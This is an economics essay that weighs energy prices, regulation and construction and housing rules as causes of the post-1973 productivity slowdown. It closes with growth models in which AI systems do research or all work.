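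Hulten, Robertson and Wykoff, in *Energy Obsolescence and the Productivity Slowdown*, used the prices of second-hand equipment to test whether higher energy prices had made existing machines obsolete. If so, buyers should have paid less for machines that used a lot of fuel. But the prices of used machine tools and construction equipment did not generally fall after the oil shocks, and construction equipment, which uses more energy than machine tools, tended to become more expensive. The test covers only a few kinds of machine, and power stations and steelworks are seldom sold second-hand. Still, widespread obsolescence would probably have affected the markets they studied.

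Inflation may have done more harm than the loss of energy itself. Central banks responded by raising interest rates, which reached almost 20% in the United States in the early 1980s, and the recessions that followed discouraged investment. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson argued in 1997 that this response caused most of the output lost after oil shocks, though other economists dispute their estimates. Either way, the effect should be fairly short-lived. Using data on 50 economies, *Dire straits* (Anderl and Nava, 2026) estimates that an ordinary oil shock stops affecting inflation within two years, although inflation from disrupted shipping lasts longer. The lasting damage from the recessions should also have been mainly to employment.

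A third reply is that higher energy prices affected innovation. A column in Asharq Al-Awsat argues that after 1973 innovators could no longer count on cheap, portable energy. Dale Jorgenson made a similar argument with industry data. In most American industries, new technology tended to use more energy, so higher energy prices slowed productivity growth instead of just lowering the level of productivity. This could cause a long slowdown even if energy were a small share of costs. It also implies that growth should recover when energy becomes cheap again, at least once inventors expect it to stay cheap.

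### Where and when productivity fell

The best evidence for the oil explanation is Nordhaus's 2004 study, which traced the slowdown to the most energy-intensive industries. According to the NBER summary, industries hit by the energy crises, including pipelines, oil extraction, utilities, car making and airlines, accounted for about two-thirds of the slowdown between 1959–73 and 1973–95. Nordhaus also found that growth in American hourly output was about 2 percentage points below its usual rate in 1978–82, around the second oil shock. This was the largest shortfall in any five-year period from 1889 to 2004.

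These results partly answer the cost-share argument, which assumes that the damage comes from every firm using a bit less energy. Productivity can instead collapse in a few industries. A pipeline needs almost the same staff and equipment whether it is full or half empty, so its productivity falls when it carries less oil. A high oil price also makes it worthwhile to drill poorer sites, where each barrel takes more work.

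The two-thirds figure, however, is a share of the slowdown only in well-measured industries that slowed, so it leaves out industries that sped up and those whose output is hard to measure. Governments also imposed new pollution and safety rules on power stations and cars in these years, so a fall in productivity in those industries doesn't by itself show that oil was responsible. Large slowdowns can also happen without an oil shock, since Nordhaus found a bigger one in the early 1900s.

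Some evidence suggests that the slowdown began before the embargo. *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* (Nordhaus, December 1972) reported that American output per hour grew 3.11% a year in 1948–55, 2.51% in 1955–65 and 1.88% in 1965–71. But the last period ends soon after a recession, and more recent figures from Duernecker and colleagues show TFP growing slightly faster in the 1960s than in the 1950s. It is therefore doubtful that productivity growth clearly declined before the embargo.

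Comparisons between countries give the oil explanation little support. *The Reality of Economic Growth* reports that growth in output per worker fell from 7.4% a year in 1950–73 to 2.6% in 1973–95 in Japan, and from 5.7% to 2.0% in West Germany. Both countries depended heavily on imported oil, but both were running out of foreign methods to copy. Britain was catching up much less, and it imported nearly all its oil in 1973. Its growth fell by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the United States, which produced most of its own energy, and 1.1 in Canada, which exported energy.

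### After the price collapsed

The oil price roughly halved in 1986, which left crude 70% cheaper than in 1980 after adjusting for American consumer prices. Most of the shock had gone, so growth should have recovered at least in part. *The Reality of Economic Growth* says that oil has been cheaper since 1986, after inflation, than it was before 1973, and so the slowdown should have ended. This overstates the fall, because crude still cost about twice as much in 1986 as in 1972, and about 30% more even in 1998.

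After oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, productivity growth did not recover for almost a decade. By the textbook's figures, growth in American output per worker averaged only 0.6% a year over 1973–95, then returned to 2.1%. Productivity surged in industries that made and used computers, whereas a recovery from an energy shock should have begun in industries that use a lot of energy, such as airlines and utilities.

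Nordhaus describes the energy shocks as an earthquake whose aftershocks gradually died away. But two years before the industry study, Nordhaus (2002) observed that the usual explanations for the slowdown had come to look inadequate, because there had been no early recovery even though real energy prices had fallen back, inflation had come down and the burden of regulation had stabilised. Neither obsolete machines nor high interest rates provide a mechanism that would make the aftershocks last twenty years.

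Huang (2017), in *The Postwar Growth Slowdown and the Path of Economic Development*, argues that passing shocks cannot explain a slowdown of more than forty years in nearly every industrial country. That doesn't follow, because a shock can start a slowdown that other causes prolong. In the United States, oil could have caused much of the initial drop, and the growing drag from services could have kept growth low in the 1980s.

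The 2026 war in the Middle East offers a new test. *Crude Calculations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the war had disrupted more than two billion barrels of oil shipments by late August, and cites the International Energy Agency's description of this as the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history. World growth barely slowed. In June the OECD forecast that it would fall from 3.4% in 2025 to 2.8% in 2026, as Salvador (2026) reported in *OECD cuts global growth forecast as energy shock fuels inflation*, but by December the OECD expected 3.2% for 2026.

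The oil market had a surplus before the war, and rich countries released about 273 million barrels from emergency stocks. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, while China cut its seaborne crude imports by more than 40%. As a result, inflation-adjusted prices stayed well below the peaks of earlier crises. The episode shows that a huge loss of supply need not do much harm if buyers and sellers can adjust, although the boom in AI investment was also raising growth at the time. The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if prices tripled.

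### When energy use stopped growing

In official figures, average energy use per person in the United States grew 2% a year between 1950 and 1973, from about 7.6 kilowatts to 11.9. It was 11.7 kilowatts in 2000 and about 10.2 in 2019.

*Where Is My Flying Car?*, by the engineer J. Storrs Hall, centres on this break. Hall calls the earlier trend the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who noticed it. According to The Roots of Progress, total energy use grew about 7% a year on this curve, of which Hall attributes 3 percentage points to population, 2 to greater efficiency and 2 to energy use per person. If energy use per person had kept growing at 2% a year after 1973, the average American would have used about 2.7 times as much energy in 2023 as in 1973.

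*Your Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Hall's claim that energy use stopped growing because the country failed to switch to nuclear power, and that this caused the stagnation. Hall's main evidence is a comparison of old science fiction with what happened. Predictions about computing and communications, which needed little energy, mostly came true, while those that needed a lot of it, such as flying cars and space travel, did not. The mechanism is plausible for transport, because faster travel uses far more fuel per kilometre. At a given altitude, doubling an aircraft's speed roughly quadruples its drag.

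But technologies that use a lot of energy would also have fallen short of expectations if fuel had merely stopped getting cheaper, or if regulators had made new aircraft and reactors too expensive to develop. The comparison shows which technologies fell short, but it doesn't establish the cause.

A reader of *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, Hanson's post about the book, pointed out that energy use per person had also levelled off between the world wars, as the coal era ended. Americans used about as much energy each in 1940 as in 1920, yet in Gordon's figures productivity grew fastest in a period that includes those years. Hall's theory also can't explain why growth stopped accelerating at the frontier, because American growth levelled off some sixty years before energy use did.

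France is a rough test of the nuclear part of Hall's argument. It built reactors quickly from the 1970s and got about three-quarters of its electricity from them by 1990. Its output per person grew hardly faster in 1970–90 than Britain's or Germany's. However, French reactors mainly replaced imported fuel and did not provide the radically cheaper energy that Hall wanted from nuclear power.

### Counting useful work

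Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr gave the energy explanation a formal model in *Accounting for Growth* (2005). They argued that output depends on useful work, meaning the motion, heat and other services that people actually get from fuel, food and animals. Useful work can grow much faster than fuel use. American power stations turned roughly 4% of their fuel's energy into electricity around 1900 and about a third by 1970, so a tonne of coal delivered about eight times as much. In their model, output is

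Y = U · exp[a(2 − (L + U)/K) + ab(L/U − 1)]

where U is useful work, L is labour and K is capital, each measured relative to its level in the first year, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Doubling all three inputs doubles output. The effect of each input depends on its ratio to the others and does not have to match its share of costs.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the exponent given to useful work. If it were 0.5, a fall of 2 percentage points in the growth of useful work would slow output growth by 1 point. If it were the 4% cost share, the loss would be 0.08 points. Ayres and Warr can defend a larger exponent because a factory can't run more machines without the power to drive them, so the price of energy may greatly understate its importance. Resilience's *Is the slowdown in productivity growth a result of energy costs?* adds that economists only assume the unexplained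 part of growth comes from knowledge, which they can't measure directly.

The model reproduces American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost no unexplained residual. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model counts the effect of better engines and power stations as growth in an input, when they are themselves technological progress. Useful work, capital and output also rose together for most of the century, which makes it hard to tell which drove the others. After the mid-1970s, when an energy limit is supposed to have held growth back most, the economy grew faster than the model predicts. Ayres and Warr suggest that a new source of growth had appeared.

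### Limit or choice

Slower growth also reduces the demand for energy, since people with smaller incomes buy fewer cars and heat smaller houses. After 1973, growth in American output per person fell by 0.6 percentage points, while growth in energy use per person fell by about 2 points. By this rough calculation, slower economic growth can account for less than a third of the flattening in energy use. Most of the flattening occurred because the energy needed for each dollar of output began to fall faster. It fell about 0.5% a year before 1973 and 1.9% a year after.

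Between 1973 and 2001, output per person rose by two-thirds with practically no increase in energy per person. That would have been impossible if energy were a strict weak link. Some of the saving came from importing energy-intensive goods, and saving energy also took investment and research that could have gone elsewhere. But countries clearly have considerable choice in how much energy they use. Americans use about three times as much energy per person as Italians, according to Athenaeum Review (2019), yet Italian output per person was around 65% of the American level in the late 1990s. The writer Andrew McAfee treats flat resource use as good news because it means that people can have more while using less.

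Prices are the best way to tell whether scarce supply or weak demand is holding energy use down. If supply is scarce, prices should rise while use stays flat, and firms should use more energy as soon as they can get it. If demand is weak, prices should stay flat or fall. Energy became much cheaper after the early 1980s, but Americans' energy use did not return to its old trend. Their electricity use also hardly grew between 2007 and 2020, although power was not getting much more expensive. Both facts point to weak demand.

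A milder version of the energy explanation passes this test. Energy had been getting cheaper for decades before 1970, and then its price stopped falling. If the price had been falling 3% a year and energy was 4% of costs, the decline would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Losing that contribution reduces growth every year, whereas an oil shock causes a one-time loss, but it explains only a small part of the slowdown.

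Demand for electricity is now rising again, partly because of data centres. American electricity use set a record in 2025 for the second year in a row, according to SEJ's *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects it to grow another 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026* (2026). Much of this growth comes from commercial users, including data centres, whose use is expected to rise 3.7% in 2026. This is still slow compared with the 1960s, when American electricity use grew about 7% a year.

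So far supply has responded. Developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). This suggests that the long plateau in electricity use was mostly due to weak demand. But supply may now be reaching a limit in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, buys capacity years ahead at auction. Its auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliable supply, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). If such shortfalls persist and firms drop projects that would have been profitable with more power, energy will be limiting growth in a way it does not appear to have done between 1986 and 2020.

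## Regulation: statistical studies and industry histories

By the more careful estimates, pollution and safety rules introduced around the time of the oil shocks account for about a tenth to a fifth of the American productivity drop after 1973. Building restrictions have probably done longer-lasting damage, but construction is too small a part of the economy for them to explain much of the slowdown. Some studies report far larger effects of regulation, but their methods are much weaker.

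### How rules lower productivity

The most direct cost is that compliance uses up labour and capital. A power company that fits filters to its chimneys owns more equipment but generates no more electricity, so its output per unit of input falls. Conrad and Morrison (1985), in *The Impact of Pollution Abatement Investment on Productivity Change*, derive the size of this effect:

loss of measured productivity growth = s · (k − y)

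where s is the share of pollution-control equipment in total costs, k is the growth rate of that equipment and y is the growth rate of output. If the equipment makes up 1% of costs and grows 15% a year while output grows 3%, productivity growth is 0.12 percentage points lower. Once the equipment grows only as fast as output, the loss of growth is zero, even though the company has to maintain its filters for ever.

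Delay also adds to interest costs. If a company borrows at 5% and spends the money for a new plant evenly over the building period, interest adds about 14% to the cost when building takes five years and about 30% when it takes ten.

Other harms are harder to observe. The price of permits may deter people from starting firms. Many pollution rules are stricter for new plants than for old ones, which gives owners a reason to keep outdated plants running. *Government controls and productivity*, a 1980 article, adds that waiting for approval can hold back new technology.

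Output statistics include these costs but miss most of the benefits. If a town gives up 1% of its output for cleaner air that its residents value at 3% of output, measured productivity falls although people are better off. A few benefits show up in the statistics later, for instance when workers are ill less often. The estimates below therefore concern measured growth and are little help in judging whether the rules were worth having.

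### Estimates for the 1970s

The economist Edward Denison estimated what compliance with regulations cost American firms and how much more they could have produced with the same resources. *Environmental Regulation and Economic Efficiency* (Ehrlich, Lutton and Thomasian 1985), a Congressional Budget Office study, reports his estimates that pollution rules lowered annual productivity growth by 0.05 percentage points in 1969–73, 0.22 in 1973–76 and 0.08 in 1975–78. The effect grew by 0.17 points after 1973, about a seventh of the 1.2-point drop in the growth of output per hour, and most of that increase was gone within a few years.

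Most of the other estimates that Ehrlich and colleagues collected are between zero and 0.25 points a year. The exception is Robert Crandall's figure of 1.5 points, which covers only industry in 1973–76. Calculations like Denison's assume that rules must lower productivity, so some economists treat the results as an upper limit. But the results can also be too low, because surveys of compliance spending miss indirect costs, such as the cost of keeping an old plant open.

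Ehrlich and colleagues built a model that doesn't assume a productivity loss, and compared the economy with and without firms' spending on pollution control. They estimated that the spending had lowered American TFP by 4.3% by 1982, or 0.28 points a year. They call this small, but it is more than a third of the fall in TFP growth between the 1960s and the 1970s, which was about 0.75 points. The timing is a better reason to doubt that the rules mattered much for long. The estimated loss was largest in the mid-1970s and then shrank, so by the late 1970s the adjustment to the rules should have been raising productivity growth, but growth stayed weak.

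In *Environmental Regulation and U.S. Economic Growth* (1990), Dale Jorgenson and Peter Wilcoxen used a detailed model of the American economy and found that pollution rules lower output by 2.59% in the long run. If the whole loss had occurred between 1973 and 1985, the rules would have lowered annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

Wayne Gray found a bigger effect by comparing industries instead of adding up costs. Across 450 manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1978, productivity growth fell more where environmental and workplace-safety regulators were more active, and Gray attributed about 30% of the manufacturing slowdown to regulation. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy and slowed about as much as the rest, that is less than a tenth of the total slowdown, not counting any effect on mines and power stations. Some of the effect Gray measured may be due to oil prices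 instead, since heavily regulated industries such as steel and paper use a lot of energy. *OSHA, EPA regulations, and productivity in U.S. manufacturing industries* makes the same comparison for later years and finds smaller or less certain effects, as one would expect if most of the lost productivity comes from adjusting to new rules.

Comparisons between plants have a similar weakness. Gray and Shadbegian's *Pollution abatement costs, regulation, and plant-level productivity* followed paper mills, oil refineries and steel mills from 1979 to 1990. Steel mills that spent a dollar more on pollution control produced $3.28 less from the same inputs. The difference was $1.74 for paper mills and $1.35 for refineries. But when a plant's own spending rose, its productivity fell by less, and the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The larger differences between plants may arise because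 badly run plants are both unproductive and expensive to clean up.

Regulation probably still reduced productivity somewhat. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* estimates that air-quality rules lowered TFP by 4.8% at polluting plants in the areas where they applied, at a cost of roughly $21 billion a year. This is a serious loss for those plants, but it is a one-time drop in their productivity level, and they make up only part of one sector.

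### Counting pages and words

Two studies of the whole economy give much larger estimates. Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all federal rules in force. They related the page count to output, TFP, capital and labour, and concluded that new rules had lowered American growth by about 2 percentage points a year between 1949 and 2005.

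An extra 2 percentage points of growth a year over 56 years would have made the American economy three times as large. Output per person would have grown about 4% a year for half a century, though the country has never sustained much more than 2%. It grew 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1913, when there was hardly any federal regulation by modern standards. Anyone who claims that removing later rules would double the growth rate has to explain why growth was no faster before those rules existed.

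*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020) uses data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. Its measure counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule applies to. The study can therefore compare industries that gained many restrictions with those that gained few, which is an improvement on using a single national total. Its equation comes from a growth model in which regulation distorts firms' decisions to invest in better products and methods. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 20*, the study finds that the build-up of rules since 1980 slowed growth by 0.8 points a year. By 2012 that would add up to about a quarter of output.

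Page and word counts are poor measures of the burden of regulation. A one-line ban can cost more than a hundred pages of labelling standards, and an exemption adds pages while reducing the burden on firms. The counts also ignore how strictly officials enforce the rules, and they leave out state and local law, including nearly all limits on what people may build. Even *The Growth Potential of Deregulation*, a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that relies on page counts, grants that they are an imperfect proxy. The Congressional Research Service sees conceptual and methodological problems in such top-down estimates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019).

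Whether regulation slowed growth is just as uncertain. The number of pages rose for most of the period while growth slowed, but so did the share of services and the average age of the population, and a single national series isn't enough to separate their effects. Comparing industries helps with that problem, but not when rules are a response to bad results. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, Congress wrote many rules for banks, whose business had already collapsed. Industries may also attract more rules as they mature, around the time their growth would have slowed anyway.

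### French firms with 49 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) avoids most of these problems by studying a rule with an arbitrary threshold. French labour law sharply increases a firm's obligations when it reaches 50 employees. A firm with 49 employees that invents something useful may want to hire more people, but doing so would bring extra costs. Inventing is therefore worth less to it than to a firm with 30 employees, which can grow without reaching the threshold, or one with 200, which already bears the costs.

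The data fit this prediction. The share of firms that innovate dips just below the 50-employee threshold. When demand for their products rises for reasons outside their control, most firms innovate more, but those just below the threshold respond less. It's hard to think of anything other than the law that would affect firms at precisely this size.

Aghion and colleagues need a model to extend their findings at the threshold to the whole economy, so those results are less certain. In their 2021 working paper, they estimated that the law lowers total innovation by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of the welfare loss comes from each firm innovating less, and the rest comes from having more small firms and fewer new ones. The law discourages only minor improvements. Firms near the threshold still pursue radical inventions, presumably because a very successful product is worth the extra cost.

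In a semi-endogenous model with a β of 3, a permanent 5.4% loss of research effort eventually leaves technology about 1.8% lower but doesn't change long-run growth. In the fully endogenous models, the same loss would reduce growth from 2% a year to about 1.9%. France has many other regulations, so this isn't the total effect of regulation there. But even in the fully endogenous models, where rules do the most harm, it would take about twenty sets of rules as harmful as this one to produce the loss that Dawson and Seater report.

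### Construction

The best case for lasting damage comes from American construction. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, find that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, a fall of 1% a year. They think economists' earlier suspicion, that price indexes missed improvements in quality, is probably not the whole explanation, since builders have also become worse at turning materials into finished buildings. They also find that states with more productive builders didn't gain a larger share of the country's construction, whereas in most industries the more efficient producers expand.

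Counting homes instead of dollars avoids the need for price indexes, but it ignores that homes have become larger and better equipped. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that productivity on this measure was flat from 1900 to 1940, boomed until 1970 and then plummeted. The boom shows that builders can improve their methods. Car makers kept improving, and their output rose from 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to about 25 by 2020, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*.

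D'Amico and colleagues blame local land-use rules for stagnant productivity in construction. A developer who can get permission for a thousand identical houses can standardise the design and buy materials in bulk. If neighbours can block anything larger than a dozen houses, building firms stay small and have little reason to invest in new methods. Patent data support this account. The Cato Institute's *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* reports that patents per employee followed similar trends in construction and manufacturing through the 1950s, but after 1970 they soared in manufacturing and fell in construction. Manufacturers now spend at least ten times as large a share of their revenue on research as construction firms do.

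Larger building firms are more productive, but some of them grew large because they were already well run. According to the NBER summary, assuming half of the link between size and productivity is causal, home building would be about 60% more productive if the rules didn't affect firm size. I find the mechanism convincing, but I think the 60% is a guess, because there is no evidence in the data that one half is the right fraction.

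The effect on total growth is modest either way. If home building is 3% of the economy, making it 60% more productive produces a one-time gain in output of less than 2%. If construction as a whole is 5% of the economy and its productivity growth fell from 2% a year to −1%, average growth falls by 0.15 percentage points, or an eighth of the drop after 1973. Land-use rules account for only some of those 0.15 points.

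In a study that D'Amico and colleagues cite in an earlier draft, Andrew Foerster and others estimate that slow productivity growth in construction has reduced GDP growth by 0.75 percentage points a year. Because construction is 5% of GDP, the direct effect could be that large only if construction productivity would otherwise have grown 15 points a year faster. The estimate must therefore depend mostly on indirect effects, such as expensive buildings discouraging investment in other industries. These effects are real, but their estimated size depends on the model.

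### Limits on housing in productive cities

Land-use rules may also keep workers away from the places where they would produce most. An engineer who would earn more in San Francisco but can't afford a home there takes a less productive job elsewhere. *Housing constraints and spatial misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) used a model of 220 metropolitan areas to estimate that limits on housing had lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. The estimate in their earlier working paper was more than 50%.

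The published figure became one of the best-known results about housing. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found large miscalculations in the article, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed them, according to Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Correcting them made the estimated effect even larger, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Controversy Over an Important Article Finding Large Negative Effects of Zoning* explains.

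Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a published comment on the article, found deeper problems. Hsieh and Moretti had reported that relaxing the rules in three productive cities would raise GDP by 3.7%. In Greaney's replication, relaxing them lowered output, and errors in the original computer code explained the difference. The model's results also depended on the unit used to count people, so switching from persons to thousands of persons would change the answer, even though the choice of unit has no effect on a real economy. After Greaney corrected the model, relaxing the rules raised output by roughly 0.04%, about a hundredth of the original figure.

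Hsieh rejected Greaney's criticism in a referee report, which Bet On It reproduces in *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*. Greaney seems right about the units, since a result that depends on the choice of units can't be a fact about the economy. But the tiny corrected effect is also unreliable, because it comes from a repaired version of the same model. As a rough check, if 5% of American workers moved to cities where they produced 30% more, output would rise by 1.5%.

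Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, use a separate model in which people in large cities learn from one another, so a city's growth makes everyone in it more productive. Existing residents restrict building because newcomers bring congestion and higher housing costs. Armlovich, in *New Framework for Analyzing Urban Housing Growth*, reports that average real income in the country would rise by more than 8% if New York, Los Angeles and Chicago relaxed their rules to the American median. Newcomers would gain more than current residents would lose. Spread over the 45 years that Hsieh and Moretti studied, 8% is a little under 0.2 points of growth a year. That would be a large gain for people kept out of those cities, but limits that tightened over decades can't have caused a sudden drop in the 1970s.

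### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulators made too expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines five decades of American plants to find which costs rose and why. Construction normally gets cheaper as builders gain experience, but in the United States later plants of a given design cost more than the first.

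Safety rules explain only some of this. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from what Eash-Gates and colleagues call soft costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of stricter safety requirements. At recent plants, workers got as little as a thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected.

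The costs of regulation and bad management are harder to separate than they look, though, because regulation causes some soft costs. A plant may need a supervisor because an inspector requires a signature on every weld, and crews stand idle when a rule changes halfway through the work. But American builders also became less productive at building ordinary houses, so a nuclear plant would probably have become more expensive even under the rules of 1970.

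Cheap reactors would have had a limited direct effect on growth. If electricity is 2% of the economy and nuclear power had halved its cost, output would be about 1% higher. The effect would have been larger only if energy use per person had started growing again at its old rate and this had made new technologies possible, as Hall supposes.

### Countries with different rules

Nordhaus argued in 1980 that because growth had slowed in all the major industrial countries, attention should go to equally widespread causes. American zoning and the length of the federal code don't qualify. Pollution rules might, because several countries began purposeful national regulation at about the same time, the United States and Canada at the start of the 1970s and West Germany in 1971. Ehrlich and colleagues found that these countries and Japan had set similar goals for clean air and water, partly because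 their scientists shared information.

The amounts firms spent are more informative. The table's first two columns come from Ehrlich and colleagues. The spending figures cover only new plant and equipment. The last column compares 1973–95 with 1950–73, using figures from *The Reality of Economic Growth*.

| Country | Pollution-control investment in 1975, % of GDP | Estimated loss of productivity growth, points a year | Fall in growth of output per worker, points |
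|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.64 | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| West Germany | 0.24 | 1.14 (unreliable) | 3.7 |
| Canada | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Catch-up growth was also ending in Japan and West Germany, so the fairest comparison is between the United States and Canada. American firms invested nearly six times as large a share of GDP in pollution control as Canadian firms did, but American growth fell by only 0.4 percentage points more. If pollution rules caused that entire difference, and the damage was proportional to spending, they account for about 0.5 points, or a third, of the American slowdown. This estimate is generous, because Canada exported energy when energy prices rose, which may explain part of the difference.

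In manufacturing, though, where pollution rules should matter most, productivity growth slowed more in Canada than in the United States. Conrad and Morrison found that between 1967–73 and 1973–80 it fell from 3.2% to 0.2% a year in Canada and from 2.7% to 1.6% in the United States. When they excluded pollution-control equipment from productive capital, the American slowdown became about an eighth smaller and the Canadian one hardly changed.

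Japan spent the most but had a small estimated loss, which suggests that the design of rules matters as well as their strictness. Local governments there could relax a standard that was too harsh for a particular plant. They also often set one limit for a whole site, so the firm could clean up wherever on the site it was cheapest. The other three countries did not always allow this.

The regulatory burden also eased without a matching recovery in growth. Pollution-control investment fell from 0.69% of GDP in 1974 to 0.17% in 1981 in Japan, and from 0.46% in 1975 to 0.28% in 1982 in the United States.

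## Simulations of growth with AI researchers and workers

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra people, AI that does human work could restart the acceleration, since firms can buy more AI systems when they have more to spend. Growth models support this when machines do nearly all work. If machines only do research, the result depends on how cheap computing becomes. If a few essential tasks still need people, the acceleration could take many decades.

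### A loop without births

In the old loop, extra output fed extra people, who found new ideas. In the proposed new loop, firms spend part of their output on computers and robots, and the AI systems running on them find new ideas that raise output, which pays for more AI. The new loop could also run faster, because a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the hardware to run it, while a child takes about two decades to become a worker.

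Davidson argues that AI researchers and workers would restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. The old loop made growth accelerate, so we should expect a new loop of the same form to do the same. Most models built to explain the steady growth of the past century also predict explosive growth, meaning GWP growth above 30% a year, once capital can replace labour. Davidson adds that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

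The historical part of this case is only as strong as the disputed record before 1700, but the argument from growth models doesn't depend on that record. Economists who forecast growth have mostly not expected such an acceleration. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI, so it is weak evidence about what they would expect if machines could do all work.

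Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but find that many of the other objections lack an estimate of how much growth a given bottleneck would still allow. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

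### AI that does only the research

The idea equation shows why it matters which work the machines do. Suppose AI systems do all research, people do all other work, and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on AI. Research effort R then grows in step with output, which is A^σ · L. If the number of workers L is constant, substituting into the idea equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λσ − β)

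Growth accelerates only if λσ exceeds β. With λ = σ = 1 and β = 3, it slows. Doubling technology doubles output and therefore research effort, but each further percentage gain takes eight times as much effort, so the growth rate falls to a quarter.

In the old loop, the additional people also farmed, so output grew much more than technology did. Here the number of production workers is fixed, so doubling technology only doubles output.

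AI researchers would still raise growth. If the workforce grows at rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(β − λσ) instead of λn/β. With n at 1% and β at 3, that is 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Growth still doesn't accelerate when ordinary machines, which also accumulate as output grows, are counted. Erdil and Besiroglu's sum is then 0.62, the same as after the demographic transition, and acceleration requires more than 1. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature on AI that can do essentially all work, also conclude that automating research alone may not transform growth, while automating production would.

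This calculation assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of AI research. If the cost of a given amount falls by a rate c each year, research effort grows that much faster, and technology settles at

λ(n + c) / (β − λσ)

With c at 30% and the other values unchanged, technology would grow 15.5% a year. That is far faster than any country has achieved, but the growth would be steady rather than accelerating, and it would last only as long as computing kept getting cheaper at that pace. It also requires research to consist only of computing, but some research needs clinical trials and field tests, which won't get 30% cheaper every year just because chips do.

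A fall of 30% a year is plausible for the computing itself. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

AI could also make the price of computing fall at an increasing rate. Bloom and colleagues' β for computer chips is 0.2. Suppose AI systems with a fixed budget design the chips they run on. When a dollar buys twice as much computing, research effort doubles, but the next percentage gain is only about 15% harder to achieve. The growth rate of chip technology therefore rises by about 74%. This feedback loop within the computing industry can meet the condition λσ > β even though the economy as a whole does not.

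The same reasoning applies to software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by how efficiently the programs use it. Better programs therefore act like additional researchers, and with fixed hardware, progress accelerates if λ exceeds β for software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a chance of about 50% that this loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, about 65% for a loop through chip technology, and 80% for one through chip production. These judgements do not cover whether GWP growth would accelerate.

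Accelerating progress also need not reach infinity at a finite date, though it does in the standard equations. Ord shows that this would happen only if the time one AI system takes to help build a better one shrank towards zero. If this step always takes at least a month, progress may still be faster than exponential, but the curve never becomes vertical.

### AI and robots that do all the work

Harder ideas matter much less if machines do all work, including production. Output is then

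Y = A^σ · K

where K is the stock of machines, including computers and robots. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year,

growth rate of K = s · A^σ − δ

In today's economy, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of people to operate them doesn't rise. In the simulations with AI workers, machines operate themselves or each other, so investment can keep the economy growing without new ideas. A new idea makes every machine more productive, which permanently raises the growth rate.

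Technology still gets harder to improve. If β is greater than λσ, technology tends to grow λ/(β − λσ) times as fast as capital, or half as fast when β is 3. A larger β lowers that fraction but never to zero. Technology therefore keeps improving, which makes capital grow faster, so the rising difficulty delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

The delay can be calculated for an economy with ordinary starting values. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, people invest 24% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows 3% a year, rising to 11% once technology has doubled. If technology initially grows 1% a year and β is 3, technology takes about 43 years to double, and output growth passes 30% a year after about 55 years. If β is 1, output growth passes 30% after about 36 years.

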